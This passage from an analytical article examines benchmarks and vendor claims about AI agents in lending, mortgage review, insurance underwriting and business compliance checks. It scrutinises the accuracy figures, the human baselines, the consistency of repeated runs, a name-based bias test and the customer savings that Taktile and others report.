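The agent's lead over people is much larger per document than per field, but more than four in ten of its documents would still contain a mistake.

Independence is unrealistic because errors tend to come in groups. If the agent mistakes a nine-month table for a full-year one, every figure from that table is wrong. If it puts a loan under long-term debt instead of short-term, both fields are wrong. Some documents are also messier than others. This concentrates the errors in fewer documents, so the true share of perfect ones is probably higher than 57%.

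GPT-5.2 got about 46 of the 1,312 fields wrong. If each mistake fell in a different document, 38 of the 84 documents, or 45%, would have no mistakes. If the mistakes were concentrated in three documents, with every field wrong, that share would be 96%. Taktile Labs could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number of documents without mistakes.

A count of the errors that change a decision would be even more useful. The field match rate weights every field equally, so a wrong sales figure counts the same as an error in a minor item that no rule uses. Taktile could run the agent's tables and the correct ones through a lender's rules and count how often the results differ. That would come much closer to testing the claim in its announcement.

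### How much the result can support

Spreading was the second of six steps in the bakery loan. A lender still has to choose its coverage limit, judge whether the borrower's earnings will last, and decide what to do with borderline cases. FinSpread-Bench doesn't test any of this. Its results are evidence that an agent can prepare the numbers for a business loan more accurately than an analyst, which is valuable, but not that AI can make the lending decision.

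It is also difficult to check, because outsiders can't inspect the answer key or rerun the test. The documents are anonymized data from Taktile's development partners, according to Taktile Labs' *Realistic benchmarks for financial AI*. Keeping them private protects the borrowers and helps keep the answers out of the models' training data. Taktile, which marked the test, also sells agents that do the same work.

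The claim depends on the human baseline, so the baseline deserves particular caution. Klees and Eber don't say how many analysts took part, how experienced they were, how long they had or whether a second person checked their work, as a bank might require for a large loan. If a checker caught half the mistakes, the human score would rise from 89% to 94.5%, slightly above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but still below GPT-5.2. The same checker could review the agent's work instead.

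Speed is a clearer advantage, though the agent still took 5 to 15 minutes per task in March 2026. Klees and Eber expected that time to fall considerably within six months. Wehmeyer says a small-business owner could hear back about a loan in five minutes, but at the March speed, spreading alone would have taken at least that long. Klees and Eber promised to add new models as they came out, but in October 2026 Taktile Labs still listed the results from March.

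### What general models get wrong in mortgage files

A test with public data had less favorable results, although it measures something different. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on questions that come up when a lender examines a mortgage application, such as whether the payroll deposits match the employer named on the form and which deposits are large enough to need an explanation.

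The researchers based 47 questions on ones loan officers had asked a working chatbot, and made four cases for each, 188 in total. Every case had a standard American application form and 60 days of bank transactions. The researchers invented the borrowers but copied the spending patterns of 300 real applicants, then edited each file to produce a known answer, for instance by adding or removing "buy now, pay later" payments until there were exactly three.

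Five of the nine authors work at Columbia University and four at Tidalwave, a company that sells an AI agent to mortgage lenders and helped fund the research. Tidalwave benefits if general-purpose models look unreliable. But the code and data are public, so a sceptic can repeat the test.

The strictest score, exact match, counts an answer only if it is completely right. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), the Columbia laboratory's project page, gives three of these scores, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.8% for GPT-5.5 and 51.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that got 78.0%, the highest exact-match score with the standard prompt. The three highest-scoring models were too close to rank because their results overlapped when the researchers repeated the test.

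Gemini's score of 77.1%, compared with its 95.9% on FinSpread-Bench, doesn't show that it is worse at mortgages than at company accounts, because the first is the share of complete answers it got right and the second is the share of single fields. By the calculation above, getting 95.9% of fields right would mean that only about 52% of documents had no errors.

The models also worked under poor conditions. *In a New Test, AI Mortgage Assistants Got Nearly 1 in 4* (Conte, 2026) quotes Toles as saying that the test represented "naive use", much like pasting an application into ChatGPT and asking about it. The standard prompt told the models not to think out loud, and they had no calculator or lender's rulebook. Toles said that large mortgage companies usually build systems that do better. The result is a reason for loan officers to be careful with chatbots, but it is weak evidence of how a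 purpose-built agent would perform.

Gemini got 97.0% of the yes-or-no questions right. It made most of its mistakes when listing transactions, where it included something irrelevant in 36.7% of its answers but never missed an item that belonged. Including too much is probably safer than leaving something out, because it usually means asking a borrower to explain a harmless deposit.

The researchers read 36 of Gemini's wrong lists. In 12, it had misclassified a transaction, for example by mistaking a personal loan for a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In another 10, it had accepted amounts that didn't match the application, and in 8 it lacked knowledge of the field, for example assuming that all wire transfers are international. Klees and Eber also found that the best models mostly failed at interpretation, not at reading the numbers. This finding is more credible than either test's headline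 score because two quite different tests produced it.

These errors tend to recur. When Gemini got a question wrong for one set of documents, it got the same question wrong for another set 76.0% of the time. When it got the first one right, it failed on the other set only 7.1% of the time. A bank therefore can't expect to remove most errors by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. An error in how the model interprets debt could affect every borrower with that type of loan, although a single correction might fix all of those cases.

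When Toles and colleagues gave the models the underwriting guide of Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys many American mortgages, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The guide is mostly about procedure and doesn't settle questions such as whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent.

Asking for confidence scores worked better. The researchers had the models rate each transaction from 1 to 5 and kept only the fives, which raised Gemini's score to 80.5%. Six of the seven models improved, but DeepSeek got worse. The new prompt also told the models to think out loud, which may explain some of the improvement.

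### A bias that accuracy scores can miss

Toles and colleagues also added deposits that differed only in the sender's name to a bank statement, then asked the seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. They flagged 92.4% when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in the Latin alphabet.

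A name is weak evidence of where money came from, but a borrower could face extra questions or delays because of it. The confidence method narrowed the average gap from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points. FinSpread-Bench has no equivalent test, and an overall accuracy score would not reveal the problem, because a model can answer most questions correctly and still make its mistakes mainly about one group.

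### How much a purpose-built agent adds

Tidalwave had already worked with Columbia on a smaller test of its own agent, SOLO, in late 2025. DAPLab's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* compares SOLO, running on Claude 4.5, with Claude 4.5 alone. The summary describes 90 questions about 10 invented borrowers, but the appendix lists 93 questions and 9 borrowers. SOLO scored 84.2 out of 100 and Claude scored 71.4 on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. An unreleased version of SOLO scored 88.0, but Tidalwave didn't disclose its underlying model.

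Since the first two used the same model, the difference should show what Tidalwave's software adds. In a press release promoting the result, Tidalwave's chief executive said that Claude's 42% on yes-or-no compliance checks "should worry every lender". SOLO got 95% on the same checks.

But 42% is strangely low, because 20 of the 26 yes-or-no questions in the appendix have the answer "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would get 77%. Claude may have done badly because it was prompted to reply with one word and not to think out loud. Tidalwave says general-purpose models don't understand mortgage data, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later answered 97.0% of the yes-or-no questions in MortarBench correctly without any mortgage software.

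The comparison was also uneven because SOLO could answer in any format, with a second AI model converting its replies into the required one, while Claude had to produce that format itself. On the other question types, SOLO scored slightly higher than Claude at finding transactions (83% against 80%) and lower on questions about accounts (67% against 86%). Tidalwave attributes the lower score to removing personal information from files before SOLO processes them.

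The report is weak evidence for how much specialist software helps, and it gives no human score to support its statement that SOLO is "comparable to human performance". Good tools and instructions plausibly improve a model, as the calculator did in FinSpread-Bench, but a fair test would give both versions room to reason and mark their answers the same way.

### Rules the model has never seen

Banks and insurers also have private rules that a language model can't have learned in training. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested models on the rules of a fictional insurer. Their benchmark, UNDERWRITE, has 300 tasks, such as deciding whether the insurer wants a certain type of business or what limits to put on a policy. Professional underwriters helped to design the insurer's rules and databases and reviewed the tasks.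 All the authors work for Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI models.

The agent has to search for information and ask for what is missing. Another language model plays the underwriter who needs help and gives out no more than two facts at a time. One of the harder tasks is deciding whether an applicant counts as a small business. The agent must find the company's current industry code, trace it back to the 2012 version through two other tables, look up the official size limit for that code, and then ask for the company's revenue or number of employees.

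Thirteen models got between 30% and 90% of the tasks right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 90.3%, followed by GPT-5 and Grok 4 with 83.3% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.7%. On FinSpread-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 83.0% to 54.6%. A model's result on one financial task is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, which is a good reason not to extend the spreading result to high-stakes decisions.

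OpenAI's two smaller models had trouble following private rules when asked which other policies to offer an applicant. In 58% to 66% of cases, they recommended products that the fictional insurer didn't sell. These products were common elsewhere in the industry, so the models were probably relying on their training instead of the guidelines. Larger models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92% of the least surprising tasks right and 88% of the most surprising ones.

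When Dsouza and colleagues ran the two best models up to four times and counted a task as passed only if every attempt succeeded, the scores fell by about 20%. Consistency matters to an insurer because two similar applicants should get the same answer.

Newer models soon made the test too easy to be useful. GPT-5.4 leads with 91% in *SnorkelUnderwrite*, Snorkel AI's archived results page for the same benchmark. The automatic marker agreed with human markers only 94.5% of the time, so little room is left to measure progress.

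Snorkel AI has replaced it with SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, in which agents must use incomplete evidence from several places to make insurance decisions that an auditor could follow. The best score in November 2026 was 30.5%, by Grok 4.7, with two other models within half a point. Snorkel AI designs such tests around work that current models can't yet do, so the low score doesn't mean that models have become worse at underwriting. The company also keeps this test private and gives no human score for comparison. Still, these tasks are closer than spreading is to the decisions in Taktile's announcement, and the leading model fails more than two thirds of them a year after models supposedly became good enough for lending work.

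## How well do agents investigate a business?

Taktile Labs has tested AI agents on two parts of the "know your business" (KYB) check: searching for adverse media and tracing a company's owners. In the adverse media test, an AI judge rated the agents' reports slightly higher than those of compliance experts. But even the most consistent agent gave conflicting verdicts on about one business in six when it repeated an investigation. Taktile's claim that agents can cut analysts' work by 93% comes from the same test, which covered only 47 businesses.

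Searching for adverse media is less orderly than spreading accounts because the analyst doesn't start with a complete set of documents. The analyst has to decide where to look, check that a court case concerns this company and not another with the same name, and judge whether an old or minor accusation matters. Taktile isn't the only one giving this job to agents. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that follows configurable assessment "playbooks" and combines its findings into a single index, with written reasons.

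### What KYBench measures

In *KYBench*, Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi (2026) had agents investigate 47 real businesses, from a bistro with a clean record to companies with fraud convictions, sanctions or links to organized crime. Compliance experts had already searched for adverse media on each business and sorted what they found into nine categories, such as fraud and sanctions. The researchers tried 31 configurations, varying the language model, instructions, search strategy and other settings. They published the results in April 2026 and updated the benchmark in September.

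No single number captures a good investigation, so they used several scores.

| Score | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted F1 | Whether the agent chose the right risk categories | The experts' annotations, plus extra findings that a later check confirmed |
| Risk-Adjusted Investigation Score (RAIS) | Whether the sources are authoritative and concern the right company | A formula |
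| Elo | Which of two reports is more useful to a reviewer | An AI judge |
| 20-point rubric | Completeness, the right company, source quality and severity, with 5 points for each | An AI judge that can search the web |
| Consistency rate | How often repeated runs give the same verdicts | Three runs per business |

F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's flags that are right, and recall, the share of the true categories that it found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low value of either one pulls it down. The adjustment gives the agent credit for genuine adverse media that the expert missed. This is fair, but a conviction that both the expert and the agent missed doesn't affect the score.

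An agent can also lose points on RAIS for citing better sources than the expert, because about half of the score depends on how far their sources overlap, weighted by the sources' quality. For Ozy Media, a company whose chief executive was convicted of fraud, the agent cited press releases from the US Department of Justice, while the expert cited news stories about the same conviction. The agent's sources were better, but it scored only 0.33 out of 1 for overlap. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and other parts of RAIS partly offset it by rewarding authoritative sources and new findings.

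### Agents and experts

On the 20-point rubric, agents averaged 14.60 and the human experts 13.50. The judge didn't know which reports came from people. Agents did better on all four parts, with the largest gaps in identifying the right company and judging severity. In the Ozy Media case, for example, the expert labelled two articles about the conviction as allegations.

This is a good result for the agents, especially since the people they were compared with had long experience in anti-money-laundering (AML) work. But the gap is only 1.1 points, and it is hard to know how much of it is chance without the spread of the scores. The agents' average comes from 183 runs, or about four per business. Running all 31 configurations once on every business would have taken 1,457 runs, so the average describes a small part of what the researchers tested.

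The AI judge is another reason for caution, because a language model may rate writing in the style of other language models more highly, even without being told who wrote it. Researchers can check for this by having people mark some of the same work. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test of investment-banking tasks in which the AI judge agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. Ahn and colleagues don't report how often their judge agreed with people.

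The leaderboard from April shows how much the choice of score matters.

| Model | Elo | Adjusted F1 | Average time | Cost per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1289 | 77.0% | 1.3 minutes | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1204 | 81.0% | 29 seconds | $0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1143 | 87.7% | 1.3 minutes | $1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 977 | 77.2% | 35 seconds | $0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 927 | 72.2% | 18 seconds | $0.001 |
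| *Human analyst* | *913* | – | *30 minutes (estimate)* | *$30 (estimate)* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 899 | 90.3% | 5 minutes | $0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 835 | 85.7% | 39 seconds | $0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 816 | 81.5% | 24 seconds | $0.60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest Elo score. On the scale used in chess, its lead over the human analyst would mean winning about 90% of their comparisons. But it has the second-lowest adjusted F1 of the eight models. The researchers explain that clear, confident reports tend to win head-to-head comparisons even when the other report contains more evidence. This should worry compliance departments, because a reviewer with many reports to read may be swayed in the same way.

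Three of the eight models had lower Elo scores than the human analyst, which doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that agents deliver "human-level results across the leaderboard".

### A better plan or a better model?

A strategy called "hypothesis planning", in which the agent structures its investigation before searching, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's adjusted F1 from 77.9% to 87.7%. Telling the agent to criticize its own work afterwards, or to act as a sceptic, raised the score to 85.7%. Requiring corroboration or written-out reasoning raised it only to 79.2%, and made the agent more likely to drop genuine findings in rare categories such as money laundering.

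With hypothesis planning, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 at about a tenth of the cost. But Ahn and colleagues' own leaderboard contradicts their conclusion that strategy matters more than the choice of model. The best and worst models are 18.1 points apart, or 15.5 without GPT-5.2 Pro, while strategy made a difference of 9.8 points for one model.

Some models on the leaderboard may have had more help than others. The leaderboard is supposed to use a standard configuration, but it lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.7%, the score that model got with self-criticism or the sceptical role, rather than its baseline of 77.9%.

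The wording of the task made about as much difference as the strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.1% when the researchers told it to "research adverse media" and 87.1% when they told it to "identify regulatory and financial crime risks". A bank employee could easily make an edit like that without thinking of it as a change to a control. The researchers recommend retesting after every change on at least 20 businesses with known answers. That would probably reveal a large drop in accuracy, but 20 businesses are too few to detect a drop of a few points.

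### The GPT-5.2 Pro score

GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest adjusted F1, 90.3%, but this figure is probably wrong or means something different from the others. A note under the leaderboard lists the model's precision as 66.7% and its recall as 43.8%, which give an F1 of about 53%.

The adjustment can't account for the difference. Even if the two values date from before the adjustment and a later check confirmed all of the agent's false positives as genuine discoveries, F1 would reach only about 70%. Precision would rise to 100%, but the agent would still have missed everything it missed before. The researchers may have averaged the scores in another way, for example by counting each clean business as a perfect result. If the recall figure is right, the agent missed more than half of the risk categories it should have found, which would matter much more in compliance work than its leaderboard rank.

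When the researchers allowed GPT-5.2 Pro 30 steps, it also ran out of room for text and left more than 20% of the complex cases unfinished. The 90.3% figure comes from a version limited to 15 steps.

### One lawsuit, two verdicts

Hess Services is an oilfield services company in Hays, Kansas. The same agent investigated it three times with identical inputs and each time found the same evidence, a 2020 federal employment discrimination lawsuit that the parties settled and the court dismissed for good. In the first run, the agent flagged the lawsuit as adverse media under "other". In the second and third, it decided the lawsuit wasn't serious enough to flag and cleared the company, as the human expert had.

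Nothing in the evidence explains the difference. The case was borderline, and a language model's output varies by chance. To find out how often this happens, Ahn and colleagues ran three agents three times each on the 47 businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 83.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74.5% and GPT-5.2 Pro about 71%.

The researchers consider 83.3% on par with people, since two senior analysts might well disagree on one case in six. They mention disagreements among their own annotators but don't give a rate. The comparison also favors the agent, because two analysts have different experience, whereas the agent disagreed with itself. To compare them properly, the researchers would have to give one analyst the same file twice, some months apart.

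They also write that the most accurate models are the most consistent. GPT-5.2 Pro has the highest adjusted F1 and the lowest consistency of the three, so either that statement or the 90.3% figure must be wrong.

As with the insurance tasks, inconsistency can mean unequal treatment. One company might get its account at once while a similar one waits for a review.

### Confidence routing

Ahn and colleagues don't recommend full automation. Their answer to borderline cases is confidence routing, which works as follows.

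1. The agent investigates the business and decides which risk categories apply.
2. It gives the case a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold, which they set at 70.
4. If the score is lower, an analyst reviews the evidence and decides.
5. Otherwise the agent's verdict stands without a review.

Hess Services got a score of 25, so the system would have sent it to an analyst, who would have seen that the lawsuit was over and cleared the company. Only 6.7% of cases needed a person, and the researchers report that the results were as good as if people had reviewed every case. This figure is the source of the "93% workload reduction" that Taktile now uses as a headline on its sales page for KYB onboarding, although KYBench tests only the adverse media search.

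The test covered 47 businesses, so 6.7% is about three of them. If two more had fallen below the threshold, the reported reduction would have been about 89%, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

The figure also counts cases rather than hours. The hard cases go to an analyst, and Ahn and colleagues say that a full KYB review can take 30 to 90 minutes. If the hard cases took 90 minutes and the rest took 30, removing the easy ones would cut the work by 82%. Even a confident verdict can leave more work to do. The verdict on Ozy Media was to escalate it for enhanced due diligence, a deeper examination that would ordinarily need staff.

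The researchers also overstate the amount of work. They describe a bank that screens 10,000 new businesses a month and rechecks a similar number of existing customers, or 240,000 investigations a year. At 30 minutes each, that is 120,000 hours, not the "roughly 200,000" they give. At their rate of $80 an hour, the work would cost $9.6 million, not tens of millions. Each investigation would have to take 50 minutes to reach 200,000 hours.

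Even a 70% reduction from confidence routing would still be very valuable to a compliance department, provided that the cases nobody reviews are decided correctly.

### Confidently wrong

If the agent is wrong and its score is 70 or more, nobody reviews the case. A company with a fraud conviction gets its account, and the bank may not learn of the mistake until the police or a journalist finds it. Ahn and colleagues don't report how many of the confident verdicts were wrong, which is the figure a bank most needs.

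Their test was also too small to establish how often the agent is wrong about businesses that pass without a review. There would have been about 44 of these. Even if the agent had been right about all 44, its true error rate could still be almost 7%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). A bank that screened 10,000 businesses a month would let about 9,300 through automatically, and an error rate of 1% would mean about 93 wrong verdicts a month.

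The threshold also appears to miss many of the inconsistent cases, although the researchers say that routing catches them. Claude Opus 4.6 gave conflicting verdicts on about 17% of businesses, but only 6.7% went to a person. If both figures count businesses and describe the same setup, at least one business in ten got conflicting verdicts that nobody reviewed.

The way the system combines scores may be a weakness. For Hess Services, it used the highest score across all nine categories. If each score measures how sure the agent is about that category, a high score in an easy category could hide a low score in a difficult one. An agent with a score of 95 on sanctions and 30 on fraud would pass with 95. Using the lowest score would be safer but would send more cases to people.

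A bank could also run the agent three times on each business and send any case where the results disagree to an analyst. At about $1.20 a run, this would cost about $3.60 per business, and it would still be a large saving even with analysts reviewing roughly one case in six.

Repeated runs wouldn't catch the most dangerous error, a search that misses the evidence. For example, a company's owner might have a conviction in another country under an earlier company name. If the agent missed it in all three runs, the results would agree and nothing would mark the case as uncertain. Random rechecks, like those for spread accounts, would help, preferably with different search tools. If analysts rechecked 300 confidently cleared cases and found no mistakes, the bank could be fairly sure that the error rate was below 1%. At 30 minutes each, that would take 150 hours.

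Ahn and colleagues are more reassuring about false positives. They found that every source behind a false positive was real. In 69% of these cases, the agent had flagged something true but too minor, too old or too loosely connected to the business. Only 1.5% involved the wrong company. An analyst can usually correct these mistakes by reading the source carefully.

### The search engine behind the test

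The agents in KYBench did all their searching with Parallel, which builds web search for AI agents. Taktile Labs' *Team* page lists Parallel's founder, former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, as a member of its advisory board. Index Ventures, which led Taktile's seed round, also co-led Parallel's $100 million Series A in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former Twitter CEO Parag Agrawal's AI startup Parallel raises $100M* (2025). Taktile offers Parallel's search to its customers as a data connection, according to Taktile's *Parallel* page.

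These ties don't mean the results are false, but they matter for one of KYBench's arguments. KYBench argues that ordinary search engines are poorly suited to compliance because they rank news stories above court records and official notices, whereas Parallel ranks the official sources first. This is plausible, but Ahn and colleagues didn't test it, since no agent used any other search engine. Parallel benefits from the claim because it sells its own checks on companies, including adverse media and ownership.

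The choice of search tool also affects the comparison with people. RAIS and the rubric both reward authoritative sources, which Parallel is built to return. If the human experts used an ordinary search engine, some of the agents' lead comes from the search tool rather than the language model, and an analyst with the same tool might do better. The results therefore apply to an agent with Parallel, and a bank using another search supplier would have to run its own test.

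### What a screening costs

The September update compares 25 models by their total cost per business. Taktile Labs adds the fee for running the language model, the cost of the time analysts spend on false positives, and the cost of missed findings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the cheapest of the ten models in the summary, at $3.46. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.80, GPT-5.6 Sol $3.81 and Claude Sonnet 5 $3.93. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had recommended in April, cost $4.54, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, cost $5.11.

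This is a better measure than the fee, because a bank that chose a model by fee alone could easily end up paying more overall. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $1 per business to run, so mistakes probably account for most of the $4.54.

But the calculation values a missed finding at 30 minutes of work, or about $30 at the lower hourly rate in the April study. That might cover an analyst's time to find what the agent missed, but it is far less than the cost of opening an account for a fraudster. As a hypothetical example, if an agent missed something serious at one business in 500, and each miss cost the bank $10,000 in losses and penalties, that would add $20 per business, several times the whole published cost. Any realistic price for a serious miss would favor the models with the highest recall and could change the ranking.

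The $3.46 also isn't directly comparable with the $30 for a human investigation. The human figure is an estimate based on industry norms, and it leaves out the cost of quality checks, paperwork and the analyst's mistakes. Agents are almost certainly cheaper, but how much cheaper is uncertain.

The summary of the update doesn't mention the hours or the GPT-5.2 Pro score. Taktile's *Why KYB complexity keeps growing* still uses the April comparison with people, but it cautiously advises banks to start with one narrow problem and to use shadow mode to compare the agent's evidence and consistency as well as its verdicts.

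### Tracing the owners

The other test, UBO-Bench, checks whether agents can trace a company's ultimate owners, whom banks call beneficial owners. Moritz Geist, Ahn and Eber published it in September 2026. According to Taktile Labs' *Benchmarks*, it has 104 cases in which an agent traces ownership through British and German company registers, and 121 in which the agent must identify the next steps for a human reviewer.

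Tracing ownership requires both searching and calculation. Suppose Anna owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 30% of a bakery. Multiplying the shares gives her 18% of the bakery, so she wouldn't be a beneficial owner under a rule that counts anyone with more than 25%. But she would count under a rule based on control, because she controls the holding company and decides how it votes its 30%. An agent can therefore read every document correctly and still name the wrong people if it applies the wrong country's rule. UBO-Bench measures how much it helps to configure the agent for each country.

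The scoring is stricter than KYBench's. A case counts only if the agent gets everything right, including the owners, the outcome for each company and any conflicts in the records. A computer program does the marking instead of an AI judge, which a well-written report could sway. This is possible because ownership on a register has a definite answer, unlike the seriousness of an old lawsuit. Taktile Labs' summary describes the design but gives no scores.

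The 121 next-step cases may be closer to what a bank needs, since registers are often incomplete and a good agent has to recognize when it can't finish the investigation. If the chain leads to a company in a country with no public register, the agent should stop and tell the analyst which document to request.

Even a perfect score would only mean the agent had read the registers correctly. Indicator's *Finding the real owner of a company* explains that Companies House, the British register, often doesn't list the person who ultimately controls a company. Its example is a pair of cryptocurrency exchanges, Zedcex and Zedxion, which handled about $1 billion in transfers to people and organizations affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The register listed the same woman as the person with significant control of both. An agent that reported her name would have read the register correctly,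 but the bank would still have had to find out who was really in charge.

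## What have Taktile's customers gained?

Taktile's customers have mostly gained time. Their staff handle cases faster, and their credit teams can change rules without waiting for engineers. The published results include almost no evidence on whether customers' decisions improved. Of the three results in the funding announcement, only the 75% fall in AML false positives can be traced to a named customer. The 95% automation rate in business underwriting has no identifiable source, and the $90 million saving at a large insurer is a forecast.

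### 95% of what?

Taktile didn't name the lender behind the 95% figure or give the period or starting rate. Tearsheet, relying on Taktile's statements, reports "up to 95%" for small-business underwriting, so the figure is a best case.

The 95% figures for two named customers measure time saved rather than a share of decisions. Breakout Finance, an American lender to small businesses, cut its underwriting time by up to 95%, from an hour to as little as three minutes per decision, according to Taktile. Credix, a Latin American payments company, cut decision time by 95% on repetitive tasks such as raising credit limits, according to Taktile's *Build or buy?*. The announcement may refer to a third customer, or someone at Taktile may have restated time saved as a share of decisions.

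The automation rate can differ widely from the share of time saved. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications, of which 950 take five minutes each and 50 take four hours each (all numbers here are invented). Automating the 950 short ones gives an automation rate of 95% but removes only 28% of the work, or 79 of 279 hours. Another lender might cut every review from an hour to three minutes but still have a person decide each case. It would save 95% of the time with an automation rate of zero.

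Neither measure shows how many decisions were right. If a lender decides 95% of 10,000 applications automatically, and 2% of those decisions are wrong, it makes 190 wrong decisions. Their cost depends on the type of mistake. If 100 are loans to firms that can't repay, at a hypothetical loss of $30,000 each, the lender loses $3 million. If the other 90 are refusals of sound firms, each worth $3,000 in profit, it gives up $270,000 and never learns that those firms were sound. Automation could still be an improvement on analysts, who would make 285 mistakes if they got 3% of the same cases wrong.

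Cobalt Intelligence's *Goldman Sachs Backs Taktile With $110M*, a newsletter article from a company that sells data to lenders, similarly objects that Taktile has published no default or loss data for the loans its customers approve automatically.

### The 75% cut in false positives

The 75% comes from Finom, which provides accounts, payments and invoicing to more than 200,000 European companies. Before Finom adopted Taktile, only Finom's developers could change the rules that flag suspicious payments, and a change could take months. According to Taktile's *Smarter financial crime detection*, Finom's compliance team can now change a rule in under 15 minutes and use different rules for Italy and the Netherlands. The only indication of the period is a remark by Finom's transaction risk manager, Tom Bright, who compares his dashboards with those of "6-12 months ago".

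AI had some part in this. For example, a model can identify whether "tank" in a payment description means a military vehicle or a car's fuel tank, which helps decide whether a person should review the payment. But Taktile mainly credits faster rule updates and steady refinement of the logic, and doesn't say how much the model contributed.

Taktile has since used the figure more loosely. It cites the figure in an article promoting AML agents but cuts Bright's reference to 6–12 months from the quotation. Its home page lists "75% fewer false positives" under the onboarding of new businesses, although Finom's result concerns transactions.

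Finom's other figures are inconsistent. Total transaction alerts fell by 60%, but alerts per active customer fell by only 40%. If both figures covered the same alerts and period, Finom would have lost a third of its active customers (0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67), yet Taktile describes Finom as growing. The two percentages probably have different starting dates or definitions.

Taktile's more serious omission is the number of real cases Finom caught before and after. Without those counts, the 75% drop in false positives doesn't show whether Finom now misses more real cases. Suppose 1,000 alerts contain 50 real cases. Cutting the 950 false ones by 75% leaves about 238. If all 50 real cases are still flagged, investigators have 288 alerts to read, and about one in six is genuine, up from one in 20. If the new rules miss 20 of the real cases, false positives have still fallen by 75%, and investigators have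 only 268 alerts to read.

Taktile says that Finom preserved "control effectiveness" but gives no number. *Large Retail Bank Uses AI to Reduce False Positives by 33%*, from the competing supplier NICE Actimize, reports that an American bank kept 100% of its true positives. That is more useful than a 75% cut with no such figure, although it is also a supplier's claim, and a bank can only check it against the crimes it knows about.

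### The $90 million forecast

Taktile describes the $90 million as "projected cost efficiencies" in claims processing at one of the world's largest insurers. The announcement doesn't specify whether the sum covers one year or several, how many claims are involved, or what they cost to process now. Tearsheet adds that the insurer's automation rate for claims more than doubled but omits the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85%.

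The insurer could be Allianz, which Taktile names as a customer. Tearsheet says the insurer has a formal partnership with a leading AI laboratory, and Allianz has one with Anthropic. This is a guess, and other insurers may fit. If it is right, the savings may not all come from Taktile's software, because Allianz and Anthropic are also developing agents for motor and health claims.

The $90 million figure may have started as a sales estimate. In *Claims settled faster and smarter*, Taktile tells insurers that it will "size the business case up front" and won't start work without one. That is a sensible way to choose projects, but it produces a number before there are any results. The same page advertises other gains but not the $90 million.

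An invented example shows how such an estimate might work. An insurer that handles 3 million claims a year and saves half an hour on each, at $60 an hour, would save $90 million of staff time. It would keep that money only if it spent less on staff, and it would still have to pay for the software. The estimate also ignores payment errors. If the average claim were $3,000, the insurer would pay out $9 billion a year, and overpaying by 1% would cost $90 million, as much as the staff time saved.

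### Gains that don't need agents

The Breakout and Credix stories probably date from late 2024, before Taktile launched its underwriting agents in September 2025. Taktile appears to list its articles from newest to oldest, and the two stories fall between its notices of G2's Fall 2024 and Winter 2025 software rankings. The 95% time savings therefore probably came from rules, data connections and other automation rather than the agents.

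The same doubt applies to the claim in Taktile's launch announcement that agents let banks process five times more small-business loans without extra staff. The announcement names no customer that has done this. Breakout reported three to five times its previous capacity before the agents went on sale.

Older kinds of decision software have produced similar results. FICO's *SA Taxi* describes a South African lender that automated 70% of its credit decisions and cut decision time from two hours to 10 minutes. FICO's *Banco Santa Cruz Cuts Policy Change Cycles from 90 to 2 Days* (2026) describes a Dominican bank that used a rival platform to make an improvement comparable to MagaluPay's 40-minute policy change. These gains are valuable, but they mostly come from letting credit staff edit the rules themselves.

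### What AI has added

Three Taktile case studies give a better idea of what language models contribute: *How a fast-growing fintech tripled customer onboarding capacity*, *Streamlining claims operations* and *Up to 83% faster case review*.

| Customer | Work | Reported gain | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed financial technology company | Onboarding and underwriting businesses | Onboarding time down 75%, underwriting time down 50% | Underwriters |
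| Greenlight Rent | Claims on rental-deposit insurance | Manual work down 50%, processing time down 80% | Licensed claims adjusters |
| Willow Wealth | Reviewing suspicious transactions | Complex cases cut from 45–60 minutes to about 10 | The financial crimes manager |

A person still decides in all three, so these results are a weak guide to what happens when an agent decides alone. But the gains are plausible, because the AI collects documents, extracts figures and summarizes evidence, which is close to the work agents did well in the spreading benchmark.

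Some customers claim larger gains in capacity than their time savings would explain. Greenlight Rent says it handled three times as many claims with no new hires, after a merger that had led its co-founder to consider adding 40 people. Even with half the manual work per claim, three times as many claims would mean 50% more work in total. The merger may have brought in extra adjusters, or the existing ones may have had time to spare. The manager at Willow Wealth is confident he can handle ten times the volume, but his reviews are at most six times as fast.

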